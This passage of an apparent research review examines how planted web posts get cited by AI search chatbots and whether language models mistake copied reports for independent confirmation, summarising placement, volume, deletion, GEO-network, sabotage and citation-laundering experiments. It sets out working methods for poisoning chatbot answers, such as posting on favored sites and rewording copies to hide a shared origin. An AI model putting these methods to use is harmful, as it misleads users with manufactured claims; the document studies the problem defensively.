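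cite rate = answers that link to at least one of the posts / all answers

marker appearance rate = answers whose text contains at least one marker / all answers

The cite rate measures how often a page is cited, and the marker appearance rate measures how often it is used. Neither shows that an answer endorsed the claim, because an answer that mentioned a marker only to doubt it would still count.

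### The baseline experiment

In the first experiment, each of nine favored sites carried one article on each of three topics, for a total of 27 articles. Two of the topics, an engineering concept and an ergonomic keyboard, were invented. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers asked every platform five questions a day about each topic for a week.

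Of the 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) linked to one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker. Eight of the ten platforms cited an article about the invented concept during the week. Qwen cited only articles on the other two topics, and DeepSeek cited none of the articles.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the rates from the day each platform first cited an article on the topic:

| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Cite rate | Marker appearance rate |
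|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates leave out platforms and days with no citations, so they describe how often a platform cites an article once it has started citing it. They also understate the gap between the topics. The researchers asked about both equally often, but got 129 answers with citations for the invented concept and 16 for the debate.

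The contrast favors the view that articles get cited by filling a void, since they did best where they had no competition. But the questions differed too, because a question about a made-up concept matches few pages except the planted ones, while one about programmers' jobs matches thousands. The researchers caution that they can't separate the effect of the topic's novelty from the effects of competition or the questions' purpose.

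The keyboard was also fictional, but its marker rate was close to the debate's. The questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, which brought in real keyboards as competitors. A fictional subject is therefore not enough to create a void if the question also covers real things.

The debate gives the containment view some support, because only three of 85 answers repeated a marker even after the platforms had begun citing the articles. However, the marker rate would not count any answer that adopted an article's opinion without repeating its invented statistics.

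Platforms also differed in how they used the articles they cited. For the invented concept, Doubao linked to an article in 30 of 35 answers and included a marker in 23. Perplexity linked to an article in 13 of 35 answers and never included a marker.

### Ten more invented topics

The researchers then tried ten new subjects, including a snack shop, a toy, a theme park and a bookstore. They published one post about each on three sites that had worked well in the baseline, and asked all ten platforms three questions a day about each subject for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) linked to a post and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker.

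Nine of the ten topics succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%. A topic needed only one citation or marker in 210 answers to count as a success, but the nine had cite rates between 22% and 58%. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the platforms apparently misread.

This replication shows that the baseline result was not limited to one invented concept. In the baseline, the invented concept appeared on nine sites and had a cite rate of about 38% over the whole week, assuming the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the topics. The new topics appeared on only three sites and reached 32%. The six additional sites may therefore have added little, though the topics and questions also differed.

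Neither experiment can show whether a claim gets cited because of where it is posted or because few other pages cover the topic, since most of the topics were invented and all the posts were on favored sites. Both experiments also lacked a comparison group with a post on only one site.

### Citations to deleted pages

The researchers kept questioning the platforms about the 27 baseline articles for 15 days. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. After the measurements on day 11, the researchers deleted every article.

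Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept on days 12 to 15, and several other platforms occasionally did too. Citations for the debate had disappeared by day 12. The platforms were probably using stored copies or an index they had not yet refreshed. Four days is too short to show how long this lasts.

Deleting even one post may not immediately remove its claim from chatbot answers. This weakens one argument for publishing many pages, that a large campaign is harder to undo than a single post.

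### One good site against many poor posts

For the placement experiment, Liu and colleagues chose five little-visited travel destinations and wrote two articles about each. They put one on a site that AI platforms often cited and the other on a site the platforms rarely or never cited. The two articles had the same structure and length and went up at the same time, but made conflicting claims so that the researchers could tell which one a platform had used.

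In all five pairs, the article on the favored site was the first to be cited or to have a marker repeated. If neither kind of site had an advantage, the probability of this result would be 1 in 32.

The researchers then added posts to the disfavored sites until one of them produced a citation or marker on any platform. The most successful of these sites, which had received three of the 17,211 citations in the earlier map, needed 20 posts. A self-hosted blog with 40 posts still had no citations a week later.

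This is the best evidence for the placement view, and it counts against the idea that enough pages can make up for a poor site. The independence formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, suggests why. If a search engine hasn't indexed a blog, each page's chance p of reaching the model is zero, so the chance that at least one page reaches it is also zero, whether the blog has 40 pages or 4,000.

However, the comparison has a flaw. The paper's list of topics shows that the favored site had the more encouraging article about the destination in all five pairs, although the paper describes the articles' positions as counterbalanced. Platforms may prefer encouraging articles when answering questions about travel plans. This could have affected which article came first, but it is unlikely to explain why 40 posts got no citations at all.

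Personal websites can still work, despite the blog's failure. Newser reports that Thomas Germain's hot-dog article, a single page on his own site, influenced Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT within a day, though not Claude. Pages on an established site also did well in the Abu Dhabi experiment. A page's success may depend on whether a search engine already visits the site regularly, rather than on whether the site is among the most cited.

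### From one post to twenty

To test the effect of volume, Liu and colleagues invented six pieces of futuristic equipment, such as a powered backpack and a brain implant, and published between one and 20 posts about each, all on Sohu, a favored Chinese site. They then asked all ten platforms five questions about each item and counted the links to their posts.

| Posts | Citations | Citations if growth were proportional | Citations per post |
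|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 48 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 120 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 240 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 360 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 480 | 6.4 |

Twenty times as many posts brought 5.3 times as many citations. On average, each doubling of the number of posts increased citations by about 47%, rather than doubling them.

Citations rose with each increase in the number of posts, which gives the volume view some support. Six results in random order would have only a 1 in 720 chance of being in ascending order. But each row is a different invented item, published at a different time, so the number of posts was not the only difference. Items with distinctive names may be easier to find, and earlier posts had more time to be indexed.

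Each of the ten topics in the replication had three posts, but the number of answers with a citation still ranged from 47 to 122 among the nine successful topics, a factor of 2.6. In the volume experiment, going from two posts to 20 multiplied citations by only 2.1, so a difference between topics could be as large as the apparent effect of 18 more posts. It might also explain why the item with two posts had more than twice as many citations as the item with one.

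The researchers also counted links, and one answer can link to several posts. If they put each question to each platform once, there were 50 answers per item, and 24 of them cited the single post. ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any of the posts, so at most 40 answers could have cited one at any level. The number of answers affected could then have grown by no more than two-thirds, while the number of links grew fivefold. Much of the increase in links would come from answers that already had one. Extra links might make a claim look better supported, but they don't expose more users to it.

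The pattern also varied by platform. Grok's citations kept rising as the number of posts increased, while Wenxin's and Doubao's peaked at 15 posts. Google AI cited only the items with the fewest posts.

### A commercial network

A study of a real promotional network gives less support to the idea that publishing more pages gets a claim cited. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and used the accounts that published them to find others. They examined 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and inferred that 466,357 of the accounts' posts were paid promotion.

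The researchers chose 14 brands with long-running campaigns and asked eight AI assistants to recommend products or services in each brand's category. The assistants named the promoted brand in 52% of 334 answers, compared with 68% for a leading competitor. Brands with more posts over the previous year were not named more often. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the rank correlation between a brand's number of posts and how often it was named was −0.26, which was not statistically significant. In a separate test of 40 other brands, it was −0.002.

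This doesn't prove that posts have no effect. Brands that assistants seldom mention may buy more posts for that reason, which could hide a real benefit. All 14 brands also had large campaigns already, so the comparison can't show what a brand gains from its first few posts.

Where the posts appeared mattered more. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the brands in a smaller set of questions, but only 4 of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. Most of Baijiahao's advantage came from Wenxin, which has the same owner and took 27% of its citations from the site. The other assistants cited the network's posts mainly through copies on news portals and other websites.

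Those copies suggest a way to reconcile the two views. Because AI platforms favor different websites, a claim posted on several sites is more likely to appear on one that a given platform uses. The number of suitable sites may therefore matter more than the number of posts. The Fudan volume experiment could not test this because all its posts were on Sohu.

### One claim on many websites

In two live tests, the marketing agency Reboot spread a claim over several domains. In the first, which Sissons describes in *Can AI responses be influenced?*, the agency put a ranking of attractive bald men on ten old domains with little authority and placed its own chief executive at the top. ChatGPT and Perplexity often repeated that ranking, but Gemini and Claude did not. When ChatGPT answered without searching, it left the executive out.

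The second test, in Sissons's *Testing competitor sabotage in AI responses*, used ten more established sites to publish damaging claims about an invented man. Of the 11 models tracked, only ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the sites. Perplexity included the claims in its description of him, while ChatGPT warned that no reliable source supported them.

Neither test included a comparison in which the same claim appeared on only one site. Publishing on ten domains was enough to influence some chatbots, but Germain did that with one, so the other nine may have been unnecessary.

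A laboratory experiment did vary the number. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave deep-research agents 100 tasks and added false documents to the material they could search. Each document on a task supported the same false conclusion but came from a different invented institution. Across six combinations of agent and model, the share of reports that adopted the conclusion was:

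| False documents | Reports adopting the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The first document had nearly all the effect, but Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to repetition. It adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Adding more than three made no clear difference.

The apparent publisher had a larger effect on Gemini, which adopted the conclusion in 54% of reports when the invented institutions were prestigious and 8% when they were obscure. This supports the placement view in a different way from the Fudan experiments, because a respected name may make a model more likely to repeat a claim after it has found the page. However, the researchers supplied the documents directly, so the experiment can't show how many pages a claim needs to be found on the live web.

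Two other laboratory studies kept the number of reports at three and changed only the number of publishers. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, found almost no difference. A small model wrongly marked a claim as verified in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one. In half the tasks, it was already wrong every time with one publisher, so its error rate on those tasks could not rise.

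*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two small models were much more likely to accept a claim when three copies came from three news outlets than when all three came from one. Phi4 accepted the claim 90% of the time with three outlets and 62% with one. For Llama 3.2, the rates were 71% and zero. Both studies gave the reports to the model directly, so they tested how it judged the reports, not whether a search would retrieve them.

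### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would vary the number of posts, the number of websites, the kind of website and the amount of competing material independently of each other. Researchers could invent 120 harmless products and randomly assign 40 to each of three publishing plans:

- one post on one website
- ten posts on one website
- one post on each of ten websites

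Under each plan, posts about half the products would go on sites that AI platforms favor, and posts about the other half on sites that search engines index but AI platforms rarely cite. Half the products would come from categories with hardly any coverage and half from crowded ones. The ten posts would differ to the same degree in both ten-post plans. When a plan uses a single website, the researchers would have to rotate it among the same ten sites. Otherwise, the effect of a good or bad site could be mistaken for an effect of spreading the posts.

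The Fudan replication gives an idea of how many products this requires. Its cite rates had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between topics. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16² / 10² ≈ 40 products

That matches the 40 products under each plan. The most direct test of placement against volume would compare one post on a favored site with ten on a disfavored one. It would have only 20 products on each side and could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points.

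Each view makes a prediction that could fail:

- **Volume:** ten posts should clearly beat one, even on disfavored sites.
- **Placement:** one post on a favored site should beat ten posts on a disfavored one.
- **Data voids:** one post should do nearly as well as ten in an empty category, and even ten should do badly in a crowded one.
- **Containment:** answers about crowded categories should rarely repeat the claim under any of the plans.

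The questions should ask for a recommendation without naming the invented product, because searching for a made-up name would lead straight to the planted pages. Kong and colleagues created 80 fictional brands, so inventing enough products is feasible, but in this experiment the chatbots would have to find the pages themselves.

The main outcome should be the share of answers that recommend the product, with retrieval and citation recorded separately where possible. OpenAI's developer tools allow this. Perplexity's tools have a "search results" field, but it was identical to the list of citations in every response Mehri and colleagues captured, so they had to abandon an experiment that relied on the difference. For Perplexity, researchers could therefore see whether a publishing plan worked, but not whether it worked by getting more pages retrieved or by making the model more likely to use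 them.

The experiment would also put 840 misleading pages on the public web. Researchers couldn't reduce that number by deleting one set of posts and reusing the same product to test another plan, because platforms may keep citing the deleted posts.

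## Whether models mistake copies for independent confirmation

Publishing a claim on several sites gives it more chances to reach the model. It may also make the model more likely to accept the claim, because several pages that agree look like independent confirmation. That would raise P(M | E), the chance that the model repeats a claim it has read. But if the pages copied one another, their agreement adds very little evidence. Source dependence means that reports derive from one another or from the same origin. A model that ignores it will count the same evidence several times.

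### What a copy is worth

Suppose that a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that a report of it is three times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

- one report: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 43%
- three independent reports: 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, a probability of 87%
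- three copies of one report: 1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3/4, still 43%

The second and third copies of a report don't change the odds that it is true, because a website that reprints everything it receives would have printed it either way. A reader who counts the copies as separate reports becomes about twice as confident as the evidence justifies.

A copy adds some evidence if the copier checked the story first. If a newspaper reprints 60% of the true agency stories it receives and 40% of the false ones, a reprint multiplies the odds that a story is true by 1.5, raising the probability from 43% to 53%.

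Reports can also share a source without being copies, as when three reporters interview the same witness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If k reports have normally distributed errors with the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.8. No number of them can be worth more than two. Counting every report in full is therefore wrong, but so is ignoring all but the first, unless the others are pure copies.

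### Relevance before credibility

Giving more weight to credible pages could make a model less vulnerable to weak copies. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested whether models do this by giving each one two web passages with opposite answers to a contentious question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recording which answer it chose. The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant, Llama 2, Vicuna and WizardLM, all now long out of date.

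The researchers then edited the passages. When they added a sentence at the top identifying the question the passage was about, the models chose that passage's answer considerably more often, although the sentence added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more objective tone either had no effect or made the models slightly less likely to choose its answer. A page that closely matches a search may therefore benefit twice, first when the engine ranks it and again when the model reads it.

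However, Wan and colleagues had removed the web addresses and dates, so the models could respond to how a passage was written but not to who had published it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of naming a source on 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from four families that anyone can download: Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. For each question, a model read two tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, building or product. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources.

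All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and all 13 tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So a publisher's apparent standing affects these models, even if references and tone have little effect.

### A majority or a repetition

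This preference was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting answer from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

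The first condition combines a majority with repetition, and the other two test each separately. Two people who agree form a true majority, though a weak one if neither has checked the fact. Naming both above a single table had little effect, and the models still favored the government. Showing one person's table twice added no new source, but it had nearly 90% of the effect of the first condition and reversed the models' preference.

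The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore mere repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

In the test, models had to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. A chatbot that writes out the claims in each source might detect that two tables are the same. The result suggests a bias that later reasoning would have to overcome.

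### How much of the news is copied

Copies are common even without attempts at manipulation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* compared 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, randomly sampled from a public archive, and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and would have missed many articles' copies. The comparison also relied on shared runs of five words, and it caught none of the 200 articles that the researchers had a language model reword.

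The researchers labelled 150 matched pairs and found ordinary explanations for most of the copying. Of these pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces, eight reproduced a press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices. Removing that kind of text left the overall figure at 18.9%.

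A chatbot that retrieves five articles about an event may therefore be reading the work of one or two reporters. If the original story is right, the only harm is that the answer sounds better supported than it is, but if the story is wrong, the chatbot retrieves the same error five times.

### Three reprints of a false claim

The same researchers asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models knew nothing about these people and accepted almost none of the claims without a report, so the reports were their main evidence. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

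| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The argument from Bayes' rule implies that the first two columns should match, but they differ widely for the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Copies also affected phi4 when it was allowed to answer "unsure". It gave that answer for 68% of the claims after one report, but for only 4% after three copies.

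These copies came from three different outlets. Based on the earlier comparison with a single outlet, repetition alone accounts for 41 percentage points of phi4's increase from 21% to 90%, and the extra outlets account for the other 28. For Llama 3.2, the extra outlets account for the whole increase.

This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that repetition from a single user swayed all their models, including the same 3-billion-parameter Llama. But the tasks differed. In one, the model chose between two conflicting values, and in the other it decided whether a single claim was true. How much repetition sways a model apparently depends on the question, and one experiment can't establish a general rate.

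The wording of the reports affected Gemini 2.5 Pro most. It accepted 76% of the claims after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Identical text is a clue that reports share an origin. Rewording them, which anyone with a chatbot can do in seconds, removes that clue without adding any evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only model that fully followed a note saying that the reports were reprints of one wire story, but it overcorrected. It accepted a single report 64% of the time and should have treated three copies the same way. Instead, it accepted nothing, including true claims about invented people. A table listing each report's original source had almost the same effect. A note falsely describing the copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any model, so a manipulator would gain little from adding one. A false note that reports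 share a source could do more damage by leading a model to reject accurate news.

Adding more copies sometimes lowered acceptance. With ten identical copies, phi4 accepted 50% of the claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 44%, well below their rates with three. Attributing three identical copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC also lowered phi4's rate, from 90% to 55%, perhaps because the model treated identical wording from rival outlets as suspicious.

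### Tracing a claim to its origin

Real web pages often link to their sources, so a careful reader can trace a claim back to its origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models do the same. Each of its 100 scenarios has five pages about an invented subject and a citation graph, which records which pages cite which. In one scenario, every page gives 1204 as the year the town of Veramoor was founded, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing.

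GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported that it came from a single anonymous guess. GPT-4o-mini's answer is an example of citation laundering, which is presenting a claim as well supported because many pages repeat it, even though they all trace to one weak source.

The graphs have three shapes. In some scenarios the pages form a chain, each citing the next, and in others every page cites the origin directly. The rest have two chains that look separate but end at the same page. Chains hid the origin best. GPT-4.1 laundered the claim in 33 of the 34 chain scenarios, but in only seven of the 33 where every page cited the origin directly.

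A model could avoid laundering by doubting everything, so the researchers paired each of 96 of the scenarios with a control in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. A good model should call the claim established in the control but not in the original.

Seven of the 12 models presented between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as established, and the other five did so with 0% to 5%. Those five accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they weren't simply being cautious. Among the six models that most often presented weak claims as established, 79% of the answers that did so explicitly cited agreement between several sources. When one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established.

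### Whether the links themselves matter

A model may have a low laundering rate because it followed the citations or because it noticed that somebody on the original page was guessing. To separate these explanations, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 more sets of pages in the same neutral style, with no sign of doubt. Each set had two versions that differed only in two citation links. In one version all the pages traced back to a single origin, and in the other they traced back to two.

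For both tests, the table shows how often each model called the claim established. The researchers added Gemini 3.1 Pro after they had finalized the original group of 12.

| Model | Main test: weak origin | Main test: independent records | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
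| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 18% | 99% |

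Of the original 12 models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded decisively to the links, though Gemini 3.1 Pro later did too. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done well in the main test, but they called most single-origin claims established when the pages were worded neutrally. They had been more cautious earlier because of how the original page was worded.

The neutral test is more relevant to manipulation, because someone who plants a false claim has no reason to describe it as a guess. A model that relies on such admissions will miss planted claims. When the researchers rewrote the neutral pages so that each original source admitted to guessing, no model rated more than four of the 100 claims as established in either version.

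Some models could identify the origin and still ignore it. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 identified the single origin in 91 of the 100 neutral sets, yet it called 89 of those 100 claims established. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in reasoning problems. In one kind of logic task, models that correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. A model that can spot a bad source may therefore still fail to discount it when writing an ordinary answer.

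The exact laundering rates shouldn't be generalized, but the division between models with high and low rates is much better established. Claude Opus wrote the main scenarios and GPT-5.5 screened them, and both then had laundering rates of zero. When the researchers repeated the test with scenarios by o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average rate for the five commercial models that laundered most fell from 67% to 31% and 39%, respectively. The commercial models stayed in the same two groups, though, and the five with low rates laundered nothing in the new scenarios.

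A small test with real cases gave similar results. The researchers collected 20 documented examples of circular reporting, such as the false nickname "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Given only the pages that repeated each claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established and Claude Opus presented one. In ten of the cases, the researchers also supplied the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini accepted seven of those ten claims both with and without the edit. Opus had an advantage because it sometimes recalled that a claim had been debunked.

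Live search adds a difficulty that the benchmark mostly leaves out. The engine may never retrieve the original page, and then even a model that follows links well can't trace the claim back to it. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini laundered two claims when it was given the original page with its warning, and 23 when it was given only the pages that confidently repeated the claim. Claude Haiku went from none to five.

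### Paraphrases against separate evidence

Copies might persuade a model just because they add text in favor of one answer, so a fairer test compares them with the same number of different documents. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. On a sample of 200 questions, four models read up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. The documents were either all different or all paraphrases of one.

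Paraphrases changed the answer more often than different documents did in all four models. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 75.6% with paraphrases and 63.7% with different documents. The gaps for DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B were 6 to 9 points. With 200 questions, a 6-point gap in one model could easily be chance, but agreement across four models makes that less likely. A language model wrote the paraphrases, however, and its prose may have been clearer or more to the point than ordinary web pages, which could also explain the gap.

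*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also found that several paraphrases of one statement persuaded models more than exact repetition or extra detail did. The models tested included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2.

GroupQA also contains evidence that different documents can influence models more than paraphrases in some cases. When different documents changed a model's answer, it took about 1.3 to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Paraphrases became more effective than different documents only as their number grew. They also had much less influence when the model had already read one document for each side. In that setting, Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to different documents than to paraphrases, although smaller models didn't do so consistently. Copies may therefore have the most influence in a data void,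 where search returns few opposing pages.

A model's own knowledge can also limit the effect. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its original answers to almost half of a set of well-known questions after reading evidence against them. In the experiment with news reprints, three copies of a lie about a familiar fact persuaded phi4 24% of the time, compared with 90% for a lie about an invented person. Models have no such protection when the topic is a new product, a little-known person or a recent event.

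Two other results suggest that models don't simply add up reports. Across more than ten million trials with 12 models, Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence moved an answer less than the sum of their separate effects. In the deep-research experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the first false document did nearly all the damage. But models could produce both results without recognizing copies. A model that discounts every later report would discount independent reports as well as copies, and a model that relies on the first page it reads would be little affected by later pages of either kind.

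### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now at least one generation old. The strongest current models appear to reason about dependence much better, at least when the prompt describes it. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on problems with an exact answer. In each problem, two sources made three yes-or-no reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how closely a source's reports depended on one another, from fully independent to exact copies.

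The researchers compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers when told to count only the first report from each source. This rule is correct for exact copies but wrong for independent reports, where it discards real evidence. On the independent reports, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error the rule itself produces, so their ordinary answers must have been nearly perfect.

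Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did worse. On exact copies, the instruction reduced its average squared error by 0.030, so its answers without the instruction were typically off by at least 17 percentage points (the square root of 0.030). That would be consistent with counting copies as extra evidence. On independent reports, the same instruction made Haiku less accurate. GPT-6 Luna often failed to follow the rule, but its answers to the problems with independent reports improved slightly.

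These tests were closer to probability exercises than to web research. Real pages don't state how correlated they are, so a chatbot must first work out that they are related. LaunderBench is closer to that task, but it also supplied the links between pages, and the newest models it tested date from the first half of 2026.

Research systems often use smaller models to read sources for a stronger one, so the behavior of smaller models matters here. A model's size does not reliably predict its behavior. In LaunderBench's main test, GPT-5 mini laundered none of the weak claims and GPT-5.4 mini laundered 7%, both far below the larger but older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 nano also laundered 7%, but it accepted only 70% of the well-supported controls, so part of its low rate was general caution. None of these additional models was tested with only the links changed, so they may rely on the same textual hints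 as Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Measuring how copies count

A direct test would give current chatbots the same claim with no reports, one report, three copies and three independent reports, and ask each time for the probability that it is true. The answers can then be turned into the number of independent reports that a model has in effect counted:

effective reports = log(final odds / starting odds) / log(odds after one report / starting odds)

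In the earlier example, the odds start at 1/4 and rise to 3/4 after one report. If a model gives a probability of 70% after three copies, its odds are 7/3 and the formula gives log(9.33) / log(3), or about 2. The model has treated the three copies as about two independent reports. The right values are 1 for three copies and 3 for three independent reports. A model that gives 1 in both cases also fails, because it ignores real confirmation.

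Such a test should use pages that sound confident, since planted ones do. It should vary whether the copies are reworded, whether they link to their source and whether the model receives the original page. Some cases should include conflicting pages, because GroupQA suggests that they change the result. Running the test through each product's own search tools, with a fixed set of results, would show whether the strongest models' skill at probability problems carries over to ordinary answers.

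LaunderBench can't show how often the problem arises in real use, because its main scenarios are invented and its real cases are few and hand-picked. Researchers could take a random sample of chatbot answers that cite several pages for one claim, and trace each page back. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a workable rule for this. It defines a source's "evidence root" as the place its support for the claim ultimately comes from, such as an interview, a measurement or a dataset. Two outlets that rely on the same interview share one root, and an article that only summarizes other reports has none of its own. The share of answers in which several citations lead to a single root would show how often apparent agreement is repetition. The news sample suggests that this share could be substantial, but copied articles may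 be more or less common among the pages chatbots retrieve than in an archive.

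## Whether the answer still shows where a claim came from

A reader who can trace a claim to its origin can discount the copies, even if the model didn't. But the claim's origin can be lost at several points between the first web page and the finished answer, as one of LaunderBench's invented claims shows.

Jiao and colleagues made up an alloy called Karneth bronze, with a melting point of 924 °C. The figure first appears on the blog of a hobbyist who melts scrap metal in a garage furnace. The blogger calls the number a hunch and admits never getting a clean thermometer reading. Four other pages, including an encyclopedia entry and a trade news story, present it as fact and cite only the blog. Given all five pages, GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established and "widely documented across multiple sources".

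### When a copy takes the original's place

GPT-4o-mini had the blog to read, but on the live web, a search engine might return only the encyclopedia entry and the other copies, because they match a question about melting points more closely than a long post about a garage hobby does. The reader could then see which copy the model used, but not that the figure originated in the blog.

Jiao and colleagues ran a small test of this with gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent, and a simulated search engine. In 30 runs with each of two models, the agent never retrieved the original page, although it was available. The copies listed the original as their source, so every report still named it. GPT-4o-mini nevertheless presented all 30 claims as established, while Claude Haiku 4.5 presented none that way. Naming the original source therefore helps little if the surrounding text presents the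 claim as settled.

News stories can lose their origin in the same way. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Columbia University's Tow Center compared eight AI search tools. The researchers asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address of news articles, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Digital Content Next's *AI search has a news citation problem* (2025) reports that they cited syndicated or republished copies instead of the original publisher's article. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports that more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 linked to made-up or broken addresses.

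Few people use a chatbot to identify a news article, so the 60% figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions. A link to a syndicated copy may also be harmless, since it usually contains the same facts. But the copy may lack a later correction, and a reader who sees two copies may take them for separate reports.

### Pages that the model reads but doesn't credit

Now suppose that the search does return the blog along with the four copies. The model may read all five pages and link to two. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, call the difference the attribution gap:

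attribution gap = relevant pages visited − pages cited

They measured it in 13,929 answers to real users' questions from March and April 2025. Eleven models or settings from three companies produced the answers on LMArena, a site that gives each question to two models for comparison.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no recorded page visit | 24% | 34% | 2% |
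| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Many answers had no gap at all, so the researchers estimated the average in two parts:

expected gap = P(gap > 0) × average gap when there is one

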